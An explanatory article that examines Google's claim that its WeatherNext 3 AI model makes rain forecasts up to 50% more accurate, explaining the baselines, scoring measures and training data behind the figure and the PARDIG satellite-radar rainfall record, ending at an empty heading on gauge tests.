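# Google's claim that WeatherNext 3 makes rain forecasts up to 50% more accurate

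## What Google announced and the terms needed to read it

WeatherNext 3 forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Google Research and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 3 September 2026. It is an AI weather model, meaning a neural network that learned from decades of weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. Weather services have long relied on traditional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. According to Ars Technica's *Update to Google's AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026), the main advantage of AI models is that they can forecast about as well as traditional ones with far less computing, so their operators can run them more often.

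Global weather models have been weak at forecasting rain, and Google presented WeatherNext 3 as a large improvement. In its launch post, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), Google told people who plan "a day or more ahead" that they would see "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts". Precipitation is rain, snow and anything else that falls from clouds. Google added that the gains would be greatest in regions where forecasts had been less reliable, but gave no figures for any region. It also did not say how it measured the 50%, which older forecast it compared with the new one, or which rainfall record it used to check them.

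### Where the forecasts appear

The 50% figure appears in the launch post's section on products, some way below the passage on the science of precipitation. In that section, Google says WeatherNext 3 "will begin powering" the weather in Google Search, the Gemini app, Google Maps, Google Earth Engine (a platform for geographical data) and Google Maps Platform's Weather API, which lets other developers use Google's forecasts in their apps. Pixel Weather, the weather app on Google's phones, uses the same API, according to PhoneArena's *You can now expect more accurate weather forecasts from Google*. The word "begin" and the description of the model as "being integrated" into Search, Maps and Gemini on Google DeepMind's product page, *WeatherNext 3*, suggest a gradual rollout, so the launch date may be a poor guide to when any given user's forecast changed.

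Companies and researchers can also request the forecast data through Earth Engine, the cloud database BigQuery, or Google Cloud Storage. The data include three separate hourly rain forecasts from the same model. Google's model page for developers lists one as the model's native precipitation, one as calibrated to a NASA satellite product, and one as "experimental" and based on satellite radar. Google doesn't specify on that page or in the launch post which of the three appears in Search or Maps. This matters for the 50% claim because the three do not score equally well.

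### The forecasting terms

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and computes, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move through it. This method is called numerical weather prediction (NWP), a term Google uses on its own pages. Most AI developers compare their models with the physics-based models run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

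Every forecast, physics-based or AI, starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere. Instruments can't provide a complete picture because large parts of the globe have few of them. Forecasting centres therefore correct a recent forecast with the latest observations, a procedure listed as data assimilation in the *Glossary* of ICPAC, an East African climate centre. The result is an analysis, which is a best estimate of the current atmosphere on a grid. A reanalysis provides such estimates for past decades. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, has been the main training material for global AI weather models because it has a value for every grid point at every hour.

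Google trained WeatherNext 3 on ERA5 for the years 1959 to 2015 and on HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution operational analysis and single forecast, for later years. The model also uses HRES as a starting point for each run. But an analysis is partly the product of a physics-based model, and an AI model trained only on analyses learns their errors too. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) also report in *WeatherNext 3*, the technical paper on the model, that even the newest global analysis is 6 to 12 hours old. To address both problems, they added direct observations, including satellite images about an hour old.

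An ensemble is a set of many forecasts for the same period, each slightly different, whose spread expresses how uncertain the weather is. Each forecast in the set is a member. WeatherNext 3 has 64 members, and if 16 of them produce more than 1 mm of rain in a given place and period, the forecast chance of that much rain is 25%. ENS is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with 50 members and one additional control forecast. WeatherNext 2 is Google's previous global AI ensemble, which the company introduced in Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025), a post of 17 November 2025. It worked on a grid of about 25 kilometres in six-hour steps, where WeatherNext 3 predicts rain on a grid of about 10 kilometres for every hour. (On the developer site Google dates the two models to June 2025 and August 2026, somewhat before the public launches.)

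Lead time is the time between a forecast's nominal start time and the moment it predicts. The start time comes well before anyone can use the forecast, because the input data have to arrive and the model has to run. Rasp and colleagues assume a delay of 7 hours for WeatherNext 3. At 16:00 Universal Time, the newest forecast therefore has a start time of 09:00, so what a consumer would call a forecast for 24 hours ahead has a lead time of 31 hours in the paper.

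The 7-hour delay also reduces how far ahead the hourly updates reach. Only four runs a day extend to 15 days. The hourly runs in between stop at a lead time of 48 hours, which leaves about 41 hours from the time a user requests the forecast. A weekend forecast requested on a Wednesday therefore comes from one of the four long runs.

An accumulation is the depth of rain or melted snow that falls in a stated period, such as 1 mm in 6 hours. One millimetre is a litre of water per square metre of ground. The period matters as much as the depth, because 4 mm in 6 hours is a wet afternoon, while the same amount over 24 hours may be drizzle that most people barely notice.

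The meaning of a percentage improvement also depends on the baseline and the reference data. The baseline is the rival forecast that the new model is compared with, and the reference data are the record of rainfall used to score both forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline misses by 0.4 mm on average and the new model by 0.2 mm, so the new model's error is 50% lower. Against a stronger baseline that misses by 0.25 mm, its error would be only 20% lower. A different rainfall record would change all of these errors, because satellites, radars and gauges give different measurements of how much rain fell. A 50% lower error does not mean that the forecast is right 50% more often, which is how many readers would interpret "50% more accurate".

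### Google's statements side by side

Google has also published more detailed percentages for rain, most fully in the paper. Rasp and colleagues report reductions in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures error in probabilistic forecasts of an amount, so lower is better. Compared with WeatherNext 2 and ENS, CRPS is up to 60% lower when forecasts are scored against IMERG, NASA's near-global estimate from many satellites; up to 30% lower against MRMS, a US estimate mainly from ground radar; and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. These figures hold "for early lead times". In the launch post, Google repeated the three percentages and the remark about early lead times but called the two models only "baselines".

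On the research and benchmarks page of its developer site, Google also reports a reduction of up to 50% in both CRPS and the Brier score, an error measure for yes-or-no events such as more than 1 mm of rain. For this figure, the baselines are physics-based models and the reference data are IMERG. Google repeats the figure on its model page but gives no lead time on either page.

| | Promise to users in the launch post | Results in the paper, repeated in the launch post | Result on the developer site |
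|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | Up to 50% | Up to 60%, 30% and 10% | Up to 50% |
| Measure | "More accurate" | CRPS | CRPS and Brier score |
| Baseline | Unspecified | WeatherNext 2 and ENS (by name only in the paper) | Physics-based models |
| Reference data | Unspecified | IMERG (60%), MRMS (30%), rain gauges (10%) | IMERG |
| How far ahead | A day or more | Early lead times | Unspecified |

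The result on the developer site is the closest documented match to the promise in the launch post, with the same number and the same "up to". But Google doesn't link the two in the launch post, the paper or those developer pages, and they may not be the same claim. The promise to users includes a time (a day or more), while the developer figure has none. The baselines may also differ. Google made the promise while describing an "update" to Search, Maps and its other products, which would naturally be compared with what those products showed before. The comparison on the developer site is with physics-based models, most likely ENS, since a single forecast such as HRES gives no probabilities of its own to score.

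It is also unclear why the developer site gives 50% and the paper gives 60%, since both figures use CRPS and IMERG. The 60% might apply to the first hours of the forecast and the 50% to a day or so later, when some of the advantage has worn off. Or the 60% might come from the comparison with WeatherNext 2 and the 50% from the comparison with ENS. The sentence in the paper names both models as baselines but doesn't give a separate percentage for either. Google has not explained the difference in any of these documents.

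If the match is right, the 50% comes from the most favourable of the three rainfall records. WeatherNext 3 was trained on IMERG, among other datasets, and the largest gain that Rasp and colleagues report against rain gauges is 10%.

### How the press repeated the figures

Much of the press coverage repeated Google's 50% figure but left out some of its conditions. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) included both "up to" and "a day or more in advance" directly under the headline. Android Authority's *Google weather forecasts are getting more local and more accurate* (2026) put "up to 50% better precipitation forecasts" under the headline and the time condition in the summary below it. Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* quoted the 50% figure and the remark about less reliable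 regions, but started the quotation after the words about planning a day ahead, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the figure applied to rain later the same day.

The headline of 9to5Google's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 AI model in Search, Gemini has ’50% more accurate precipitation forecasts’* went further and left out "up to". "Up to 50%" describes the best result in a range, but without "up to", the figure reads as the typical result.

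General news coverage also picked up the paper's figures. In the summary of *Прогнози погоди стануть точнішими* ("Weather forecasts will become more accurate"), on the Ukrainian technology site Gagadget, Кратюк gave the rise in the accuracy of rain and snow predictions as 60%. That figure is the CRPS result against IMERG at early lead times, but the summary omits the measure, the reference data, the lead time and the words "up to". Readers who saw that article and the 9to5Google headline on the same day would have found two different figures for what appears to be the same improvement.

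Gear Live (2026) reported the numbers better than most. Its article listed the reductions of 60%, 30% and 10% separately from the 50% for forecasts a day or more ahead, explained that a lower CRPS is better, and noted that the team that built the model also measured the results.

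## Why rain has been hard for AI weather models

By 2023, AI models had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, on many measures of temperature, wind and air pressure. Rain was an exception. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, in *WeatherBench 2*, compared the leading models over the year 2020, and HRES beat Google DeepMind's GraphCast on the score that ECMWF routinely uses for single rain forecasts. (Stephan Rasp is also the first author of the WeatherNext 3 paper.)

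Rain is inherently hard to forecast, even for physics-based models. Earlier AI models also learned from inaccurate rainfall data, and their training rewarded forecasts that spread rain too thinly. A new model can improve a lot on them just by avoiding these two problems, which matters when interpreting the 50% figure.

### Small clouds and large grid cells

Temperature varies smoothly. If one town is at 18°C, the next is probably within a few degrees of that, and both will be about as warm an hour later. Rain can start and stop within minutes and soak one village but miss the next, and in most places at most hours there is none. Most wet hours bring very little rain, and a few bring a large share of the year's total. Large clusters of thunderstorms supply more than half of all rain in the tropics, according to *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme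 and colleagues, 2026).

Many of these clouds are smaller than the grid cells of a global model. A shower 5 km across covers about 4% of a cell measuring 25 by 25 km. If it drops 25 mm of rain, the average over the cell is about 1 mm, the same as for an afternoon of drizzle over the whole cell. A model that stores one number per cell cannot distinguish the two.

A physics-based model with such cells can't compute the rising air inside a shower either, so it relies on a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from the cell's average temperature, humidity and wind. Finer grids only partly solve this. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, has an experimental global model with 5 km cells, small enough to represent most deep storm clouds directly. *Global diurnal precipitation cycle in the AI model GraphCast* (Gentile, Hunt and colleagues, 2026)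 found that the Met Office model still started storms too early in the day over land and produced too much rain over the oceans.

Forecasters can often predict a weather front's path days in advance. Exactly where a thunderstorm will break out is harder to predict, even with a very good model, because it may depend on small differences in heat and moisture that no instrument recorded. A day ahead, a forecaster may know that storms will hit a county but not which towns.

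### The rain in ERA5 comes from a model

Most global AI weather models learned about rain from ERA5, a reanalysis that largely leaves out observations of rain. ERA5's physics-based model starts from an atmosphere corrected with other measurements, such as temperature and humidity. The model then runs forward for some hours, its parameterizations turn part of the moisture into rain, and ERA5 stores the result as the rain that fell. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google's own rainfall record, describes reanalysis rain as a by-product of these parameterizations.

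An AI model that learned ERA5's rain perfectly would therefore reproduce the rain simulated by ERA5's physics-based model, a version of the one ECMWF ran in 2016. Switching to ECMWF's operational analysis doesn't solve the problem, because that analysis doesn't use rain observations directly either. In its *FAQ* on the WeatherBench 2 website, Google Research advises against using either dataset to judge rain forecasts.

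*An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* (Lavers, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compared ERA5 with 24-hour totals from 5,637 weather stations from 2001 to 2020. ERA5 was generally too wet. Its errors were smallest in winter outside the tropics and largest in the tropics, where they moved north and south over the year with the main belt of tropical rain. ERA5 generally had extreme rain in the right places but underestimated the highest totals. The researchers recommended using its rain data mostly outside the tropics.

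Some of that shortfall is unavoidable. A rain gauge samples a patch of ground smaller than a dinner table, while ERA5 averages over hundreds of square kilometres. Averaging lowers the peaks and makes light rain more common, because one shower is enough to make the whole cell slightly wet. *Diurnal variability of global precipitation* (Pradhan, Markonis and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by putting ERA5 and four satellite-based records on the same grid, hour by hour, for 2001 to 2020. ERA5 had hours with at least 0.1 mm of rain about twice as often as the satellite records did.

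For heavy rain, ERA5 has the opposite error and its amounts are too low. Schmitt and colleagues compared ERA5 with IMERG, NASA's satellite-based estimate, for 2001 to 2023. They looked at the 99th percentile, the amount that only the wettest 1% of periods exceed. ERA5's value was less than half of IMERG's across the islands and seas of Southeast Asia, and also clearly too low in India, Brazil, West Africa and the central and eastern United States. They also cite a 2026 study by Heflin and colleagues, which found that ERA5 underestimates rain from large tropical storm clusters by 25–34%.

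Gentile and colleagues note, however, that IMERG underestimates light rain, so some of ERA5's apparent excess may be rain that the satellites missed. That probably doesn't explain all of the excess, because ERA5 was also too wet in general when compared with station measurements. The bias also varies by region. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) report in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* that ERA5 is too dry over the United States, the only country that the MRMS radar record covers.

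ERA5's rain also comes at the wrong time of day. Over land, the sun heats the ground through the morning and storms need hours to grow, so in IMERG the summer rain peaks between about 15:00 and 19:00 local time. ERA5 puts the peak earlier, towards midday or early afternoon, over the Amazon, central Africa, Europe and the United States. Parameterizations commonly have this fault because they tend to produce rain soon after the air becomes unstable.

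Gentile and colleagues tested whether GraphCast repeats the error. They took one GraphCast forecast a day for June to August 2023, a period outside its training data, and compared the daily cycle of its rain with ERA5 and IMERG. GraphCast's rain clustered around midday, with very little at night. The daily cycle, already too weak in ERA5, was even weaker in GraphCast, with shortfalls of up to 3 mm a day in the main storm regions. GraphCast gives only six-hour totals, so the test can't pinpoint the hour when rain peaks. But the researchers sampled all the datasets at the same six-hour interval, so the interval doesn't explain why GraphCast did worse than ERA5.

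### Why squared error rewards drizzle

Better rain data alone would not have fixed the early models. A neural network learns by reducing a penalty that its developers choose. GraphCast and others of its generation used the squared error, which is the difference between forecast and outcome in each grid cell, multiplied by itself.

Suppose that 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring cells, A or B, with equal odds, and that the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. If a forecast puts all 10 mm in A and the rain falls there, the penalty is zero. If the rain falls in B, the forecast is 10 mm too high in A and 10 mm too low in B, so the penalty is 100 + 100 = 200. The average penalty is therefore 100. A forecast of 5 mm in each cell is always wrong by 5 mm in both, so its penalty is always 25 + 25 = 50. The network therefore learns to forecast 5 mm in both cells, even though the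 rain will fall in only one.

With more possible locations, the forecast with the lowest squared error has lighter, more widespread rain. If the 10 mm could fall in any one of ten cells, forecasting all of it in a single cell gives an average squared error of 180. Forecasting no rain gives 100, and forecasting 1 mm in all ten cells gives 90. Absolute error, which leaves out the squaring, has a different flaw, because its best forecast for the ten cells is no rain at all. That gives an error of 10, compared with 18 for either of the other two forecasts.

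The further ahead a forecast looks, the more places a storm might be, and the smoother the best compromise between them becomes. Rasp and colleagues found in their benchmark that, for most variables, the AI models lost fine detail between six hours and three days ahead, and then the loss levelled off. GraphCast's developers had trained it on sequences of up to three days, so it had learned the amount of blur that suited that range.

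### Why ensembles reduce the blur but keep the wrong rain

An ensemble can avoid compromising by putting the storm in A in half of its members and in B in the other half, if training rewards this. CRPS does so by taking the average distance between the members and the outcome in each cell, then subtracting half the average distance between pairs of members. The subtraction rewards disagreement, but only enough that the best expected score comes from a spread that matches the actual uncertainty.

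The table applies both penalties to the two-cell example. Each figure is for a large ensemble, summed over both cells and averaged over the two possible outcomes.

| Forecast | Squared error of the ensemble average | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Every member puts 10 mm in A | 100 | 10 |
| Every member puts 5 mm in both cells | 50 | 10 |
| Half the members put 10 mm in A, half in B | 50 | 5 |

Squared error penalises the blurred forecast and the split ensemble equally, because both average 5 mm in each cell. CRPS penalises the split ensemble half as much as the blurred forecast. But CRPS scores each cell separately, so it would not penalise a member that put 10 mm in both cells, as long as the ensemble's probabilities for each cell were right.

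Diffusion, the method behind Google DeepMind's GenCast, is another way to produce sharp ensemble members. The developers add random noise to past weather states and train a network to remove it. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the recent weather, until it produces a plausible future state. Repeating the process with different noise gives different states, which form the ensemble.

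Both methods teach a network to match the range of outcomes in its training data. If those data contain too much light rain and too few downpours, a well-trained ensemble's forecasts will too. Its individual members may look much more like real weather maps than GraphCast's forecasts do and still have the rainfall errors of the parameterization used to produce the training data.

### Rain in GraphCast, WeatherBench 2 and GenCast

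GraphCast, which Google DeepMind first described in 2022, predicts 227 values for every grid cell, one of which is six-hour precipitation. Gentile and colleagues point out that no part of its architecture is specific to rain, even though rain behaves very differently from the other variables.

WeatherBench 2 gave developers a common test for such models, and it used ERA5 as the reference data for rain. In the benchmark paper, Rasp and colleagues called the rain evaluation a "placeholder" for better data, warned readers to interpret it with caution, and cited large differences between ERA5 and both gauges and radar.

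The researchers also avoided squared error as the main score for single rain forecasts, because it favours unrealistically smooth ones. They used SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space), which sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain and penalises forecasts for choosing the wrong category. A day was dry if it had no more than 0.25 mm, and the line between light and heavy rain depended on the local climate. The standard method leaves out places where fewer than 10% of days are dry, but they lowered the limit to 1% because the standard one would have removed many grid points in ERA5. They suspected that so many points fell below 10% because of ERA5's frequent light rain.

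HRES did best on SEEPS, but GraphCast did better than HRES on squared error. The average of ENS's members also did worse than HRES on SEEPS, although it comes entirely from a physics-based model, which suggests that blur was a large part of GraphCast's problem. GraphCast did worse on SEEPS even though it had an advantage, because its developers had trained it on ERA5 and the researchers scored every model's rain forecasts against ERA5. For other variables, they scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis to keep the comparison fair.

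GenCast replaced the single blurred forecast with an ensemble, but it learned from ERA5 too. Google Research lists a version that its developers adjusted to HRES data for operational use. That helps the model start from the data available on the day, but the operational analysis also contains computed rain. WeatherNext 2 had the same limitation, because the only rain it predicted was analysis rain, according to Rasp and colleagues' WeatherNext 3 paper.

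More recent tests of GraphCast against actual measurements have given less one-sided results. Gentile and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that favour GraphCast. Yan and colleagues found that its short-range rain forecasts had smaller errors than ECMWF's, and Arai and colleagues found that it scored better for heavy rain several days ahead. Both studies relied mainly on overall error scores, which can hide faults such as forecasting rain at the wrong time of day.

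Loveday and Hertneky used US rain gauges to compare GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based US model with a 3 km grid. They scored six-hour rain totals from 973 runs between January 2022 and August 2024, up to 48 hours ahead. When they compared each gauge with the single grid cell at its location, HRRR had the lower overall error for the first 24 hours, and results after that were mixed. For extreme rain, defined as the top 1% of six-hour totals, GraphCast scored better at every lead time, but it forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it.

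The two-cell example shows how both can be true. A detailed model that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized for both the false alarm and the miss, while a smooth model is penalized only for the miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. To reduce it, Loveday and Hertneky treated all the HRRR cells in a block of about 21 by 27 km, roughly the area of one GraphCast cell, as equally likely outcomes. HRRR then had the lower overall error at all lead times, but for extreme rain it was better only at short lead times.

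They also statistically corrected each model's rain amounts and tested how well it could then identify the situations that lead to heavy rain. HRRR was better six hours ahead, but from 24 hours onwards GraphCast was slightly better in some comparisons. This suggests that GraphCast often predicted the right weather situation but too little rain, which better training data could plausibly correct.

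### Models that learned from radar and satellites

Google already had AI models that learned from measured rain. In *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations*, Andrychowicz, Espeholt and colleagues (2023) presented MetNet-3, which learned from MRMS, the US radar record. They argued against training on ERA5 and showed an example in which its hourly rain differed markedly from the radar estimate. They also thought its grid was too coarse and that such data took too long to become available.

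MetNet-3 avoids the blur by giving a probability for each of many ranges of rain rate. In the two-cell example, it could forecast a 50% chance of no rain and a 50% chance of 10 mm in each cell. For hourly totals, it had a lower CRPS than ENS and a US physics-based ensemble for the first 19 hours. Its predecessor, MetNet-2, had kept an advantage for only 12 hours. For the rate of rain at a given moment, MetNet-3 beat ENS over the full 24 hours of its forecast, but the gap narrowed steadily after the first hours.

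Rasp and colleagues write that regional models work only for short-range forecasts because they cover a limited area. A storm moving at 60 km/h travels more than 1,400 km in a day, so tomorrow's rain may depend on air that is still far outside the region. Radar can't supply the missing data because most of the globe has no radar coverage.

In 2023, Google Search already used MetNet-3's forecasts along with those of other models. This may be one reason Google's claim of up to 50% more accuracy applies to forecasts "a day or more ahead". For the first day, at least in the United States, Search may already have had a model trained on radar data.

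Satellite estimates such as IMERG are less accurate than good ground radar but cover most of the globe. One of the first global models to learn rainfall from these estimates was a version of NeuralGCM that Yuval and colleagues published in 2026. NeuralGCM, a Google Research model, computes the large-scale movement of air with physical equations and uses neural networks for the remaining processes. This version's grid cells are about 280 km wide, so it can't show where within a cell the rain will fall.

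The grid was this coarse because IMERG's rain doesn't always fit ERA5's humidity and air movement. For example, IMERG may have a downpour where ERA5 has too little moisture to produce one. Schmitt and colleagues explain that this mismatch makes high-resolution training difficult for a model that has to respect physical constraints. A purely neural model can learn a statistical link between the two datasets even where they are physically inconsistent.

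### What happens when only the rain data change

Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work for Google's parent company Alphabet, used that freedom in a model called Laxmi. It has the same architecture and CRPS-based training as AIFS-CRPS, the model behind ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. The important difference is that Laxmi was trained on rain data from IMERG instead of ERA5. The researchers also left out ERA5's snowfall and the usual final round of training on operational analyses, among other things, but the comparison still comes close to isolating the effect of the rain data.

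The researchers first checked how often each model produced heavy rain. Laxmi forecast more than 50 mm of rain in a day 68% as often as IMERG recorded it, while AIFS-CRPS and the physics-based ENS both reached only about 30%. Above 100 mm, the figures were 38% for Laxmi, 17% for ENS and 4% for an older version of AIFS trained to minimize squared error. The paper describes these figures as the share of observed events each model "captures", but they compare overall frequencies, so a model could reach 100% even if it put every downpour in the wrong place.

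Still, the figures help separate the effect of blurring from the effect of bad rain data. At 50 mm, an ensemble trained with CRPS did about as well as, but no better than, the physics-based model that produces the kind of rain data it was trained on. Laxmi, trained similarly but on different rain data, produced such totals more than twice as often.

The researchers scored the accuracy of 94 forecasts from February to December 2024, each with 50 members. One day ahead, Laxmi's CRPS for 24-hour rain was 19.3% lower than that of AIFS-CRPS and 20.1% lower than that of ENS. AIFS-CRPS's largest gain over ENS had been 6.4%, so changing the rain data improved this score more than replacing the physics-based model with an AI model. Laxmi's advantage over AIFS-CRPS shrank to 3.4% by day ten.

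Laxmi's forecasts were also less overconfident. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members should be about as large as the typical error of their average. One day ahead, the spread was 83% of the error for Laxmi, 66% for ENS and 50% for AIFS-CRPS.

The most extreme rain remained a weakness. Laxmi never forecast more than 300 mm in a day, while ENS did so about 10% as often as IMERG recorded it. For ten tropical storms that hit India, Laxmi had the best Brier score in 12 of 20 comparisons at thresholds of 50 and 100 mm, and AIFS-CRPS and ENS had the best score in four each. At 250 mm, Laxmi and ENS each had the best score for five storms.

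All these scores use IMERG as the reference data, which gives Laxmi an advantage over both rivals. If IMERG misses light rain in some region, Laxmi can learn to miss it too, and its score will improve even though its forecast of the actual rain doesn't. The 19.3% therefore mixes better rain forecasts with closer imitation of IMERG, and a test against IMERG alone can't separate the two. The same problem affects WeatherNext 3's scores against IMERG.

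## The rainfall record Google built for training

A developer who wants to train a global model on measured rain has few good sources. Rain gauges are accurate but sparse. Only 13.4% of the world's land meets the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual rainfall, according to a 2026 study by Su and colleagues cited in the PARDIG paper. Many gauges also report only daily totals. Dense ground radar covers only a few developed regions.

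A radar in orbit measures rain well but covers only a thin strip of the Earth at a time, so Google's researchers trained a neural network to estimate what the radar would have measured everywhere else. They call the result PARDIG, short for Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on PARDIG to produce the rain forecast it labels "experimental". Nearly all of PARDIG's values are the network's estimates for places the radar was not passing over, though Google's developer site describes it as a "satellite-radar precipitation reanalysis".

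### The radar on the GPM satellite

GPM stands for Global Precipitation Measurement, an international satellite programme. NASA and the Japanese space agency JAXA launched its main satellite, the GPM Core Observatory, on 27 February 2014, according to *Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM)*, a page in a community data catalogue. Most weather satellites only record the light, heat or microwaves that reach them from below, so meteorologists infer the rain from these readings. The Core Observatory also carries a radar, which sends pulses into the clouds and measures the echoes from raindrops and snowflakes. The rain rates in Google's training data combine these echoes with readings from a microwave sensor on the same satellite.

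Each measurement records the position, time and near-ground rain rate for a footprint about 5 km across. Successive scans cover a strip about 245 km wide along the satellite's path. That gives about 250,000 footprints an hour, which together cover roughly 1% of the Earth's surface. The satellite returns to a given place only once every few days, so it misses most short storms. It never measures rain beyond about 67° north or south, close to the polar circles.

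### How the network fills the gaps

The network's inputs cover the whole globe, unlike the radar's measurements. For each hour it processes, the network receives data from a four-hour window that starts two hours earlier. One input is half-hourly images from geostationary satellites, each of which stays above a fixed point on the equator. The images show clouds in 11 bands of visible and infrared light, and Google merges those from several satellites into a global mosaic called SatWeave. The other inputs are hourly maps of temperature, humidity, wind, air pressure and cloud cover, but not rain, from the first few hours of HRES forecasts.

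Part of the window comes after the time in question, so the network reconstructs rain that has already fallen. This is easier than forecasting because satellite images show where the clouds went.

The network uses these inputs to build an internal description of the weather over the whole globe. Its output head takes a latitude, a longitude and a time, and returns an estimate of the rain there. During training, the researchers query the output head only where and when the radar took a measurement, and penalise the network according to how far its estimate is from that measurement. The radar values are never inputs, so the network can't copy them and has to learn which combinations of cloud and air go with which rain rates.

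The researchers trained the network on radar data from 2016 to 2023. During that time the satellite repeatedly passed over deserts, oceans, monsoons and winter storms, so the network could learn from most kinds of weather even though the radar missed most storms. To produce the record, the researchers query the trained network at every point on a 0.1° grid (about 11 km at the equator) for every 15-minute step. They could use a finer grid, because the output head accepts any position.

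Google left IMERG out of the inputs because adding it made the record worse in early experiments. IMERG's sources include the Core Observatory's microwave sensor, and IMERG is most accurate where that sensor has just passed. Those are the same places where the network has radar values to learn from, so it came to rely too heavily on IMERG. The network's estimates got closer to the GPM radar's measurements but further from independent ones.

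### From probabilities to one amount

The network gives a probability for each of 14 ranges, or bins, of rain rate instead of directly estimating an amount of rain. The lowest bin, below 0.01 mm per hour, counts as dry. The others have boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1.6, 2.4, 4, 7, 15, 25, 35, 50 and 75 mm per hour, and the top bin covers everything above 75.

The training penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct bin. If the radar measured 5 mm per hour and the network gave the 4–7 mm bin a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69. At 5%, it is 3.0. The network gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each rain rate occurs in the given conditions. Like MetNet-3's similar method, this loss avoids the blurring that squared error causes.

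A rainfall record needs a single amount for each place and time, however. If that amount were the median, which the rain is as likely to exceed as not, the record would have too few wet hours and far too few downpours. This is because the network rarely puts the probability of heavy rain at a particular spot as high as 50%, even in stormy conditions.

Shalev and colleagues therefore set lower thresholds, which vary with the rain rate. For PARDIG to record at least 1 mm per hour, the network normally has to give that much rain a probability of at least 32%. The threshold is 34% for 4 mm per hour, 30% for 7 mm, 22% for 15 mm and 16% for 25 mm or more. The method finds the highest rate that meets its threshold, then moves part of the way towards the next bin boundary:

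rate = lower boundary + (surplus ÷ (surplus + shortfall)) × width of the bin

The surplus is how far the probability exceeds the threshold at the lower boundary, and the shortfall is how far it falls below the threshold at the upper boundary. Suppose the network gives a 40% chance of at least 4 mm per hour, an 18% chance of at least 7 mm, and very little chance of at least 15 mm. The surplus at 4 mm is 6 percentage points and the shortfall at 7 mm is 12, so the estimate lies a third of the way from 4 to 7, at 5 mm per hour.

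The researchers chose the thresholds between 1 and 25 mm per hour so that each rain rate would appear in PARDIG about as often as in the GPM radar data. This corrects the shortage of heavy rain in ERA5, but it doesn't ensure that the heavy rain is in the right place, so individual values can be far off. In the example, PARDIG records 5 mm per hour although the network gives a 60% chance of less than 4 mm.

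### Tests against ground radar

Shalev and colleagues tested how often PARDIG has rain in the right place at the right time by comparing it with three records based on ground radar and adjusted to rain gauges: MRMS for the United States, EURADCLIM for Europe and Radar-AMeDAS for Japan. The main tests used hourly accumulations from 2016 to 2023.

Their main score was the critical success index (CSI). For a chosen threshold, such as 1 mm in an hour, a hit is a case where both the estimate and the reference data reach it. A miss is a case where only the reference data do, and a false alarm is one where only the estimate does. The index is

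CSI = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect record scores 1, and one without any hits scores 0. The formula leaves out cases where both are below the threshold. Most places are dry most of the time, so a record could otherwise score well just by showing no rain.

For every 100 cases in which MRMS showed at least 1 mm of rain in an hour, PARDIG had about 63 hits, 37 misses and 31 false alarms. Its CSI was 63 ÷ 131, or 0.48. IMERG Final, the version of NASA's record that comes out after about three and a half months, had about 56 hits, 44 misses and 48 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.38.

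The researchers also included MSWEP, a record from the data provider GloH2O that blends satellite estimates, ERA5 and rain gauges.

| Record | US, 1 mm/h | US, 4 mm/h | US, 25 mm/h | Europe, 1 mm/h | Japan, 1 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| MSWEP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| IMERG Final | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| HRES | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
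| ERA5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

PARDIG had the highest CSI at every hourly threshold in all three regions. ERA5, the source of rainfall training data for many AI models, had barely a quarter of PARDIG's CSI at 4 mm per hour over the United States.

PARDIG's relative lead was largest for the heaviest rain, but its score there was still low. At 25 mm per hour over the United States, PARDIG matched only a fifth of the downpours in the MRMS radar record, compared with 2% for IMERG Final. About three-quarters of PARDIG's downpours had no match in MRMS. Some of these errors are downpours recorded in a neighbouring cell, which CSI penalises twice, as a miss and a false alarm.

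To allow for such small shifts, the researchers also compared the share of each roughly 100 km-wide area that had rain above the threshold. This score also runs from 0 to 1. For 25 mm per hour over the United States, PARDIG scored 0.51, compared with 0.26 for MSWEP and 0.13 for IMERG Final, so small errors in position don't explain the gap.

PARDIG did not lead in every test. For 24-hour totals in Europe, MSWEP did slightly better at moderate amounts, with a CSI of 0.26 against PARDIG's 0.24 at 24 mm. That comparison favours MSWEP because its developers used EURADCLIM in training. MSWEP also scored better on the most intense rain of Hurricane Harvey in Texas in 2017. For the Texas floods of July 2025, the researchers compared only PARDIG and IMERG Final. PARDIG's CSI at 15 mm per hour was 0.29, and IMERG's was 0.08.

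### Tests against rain gauges

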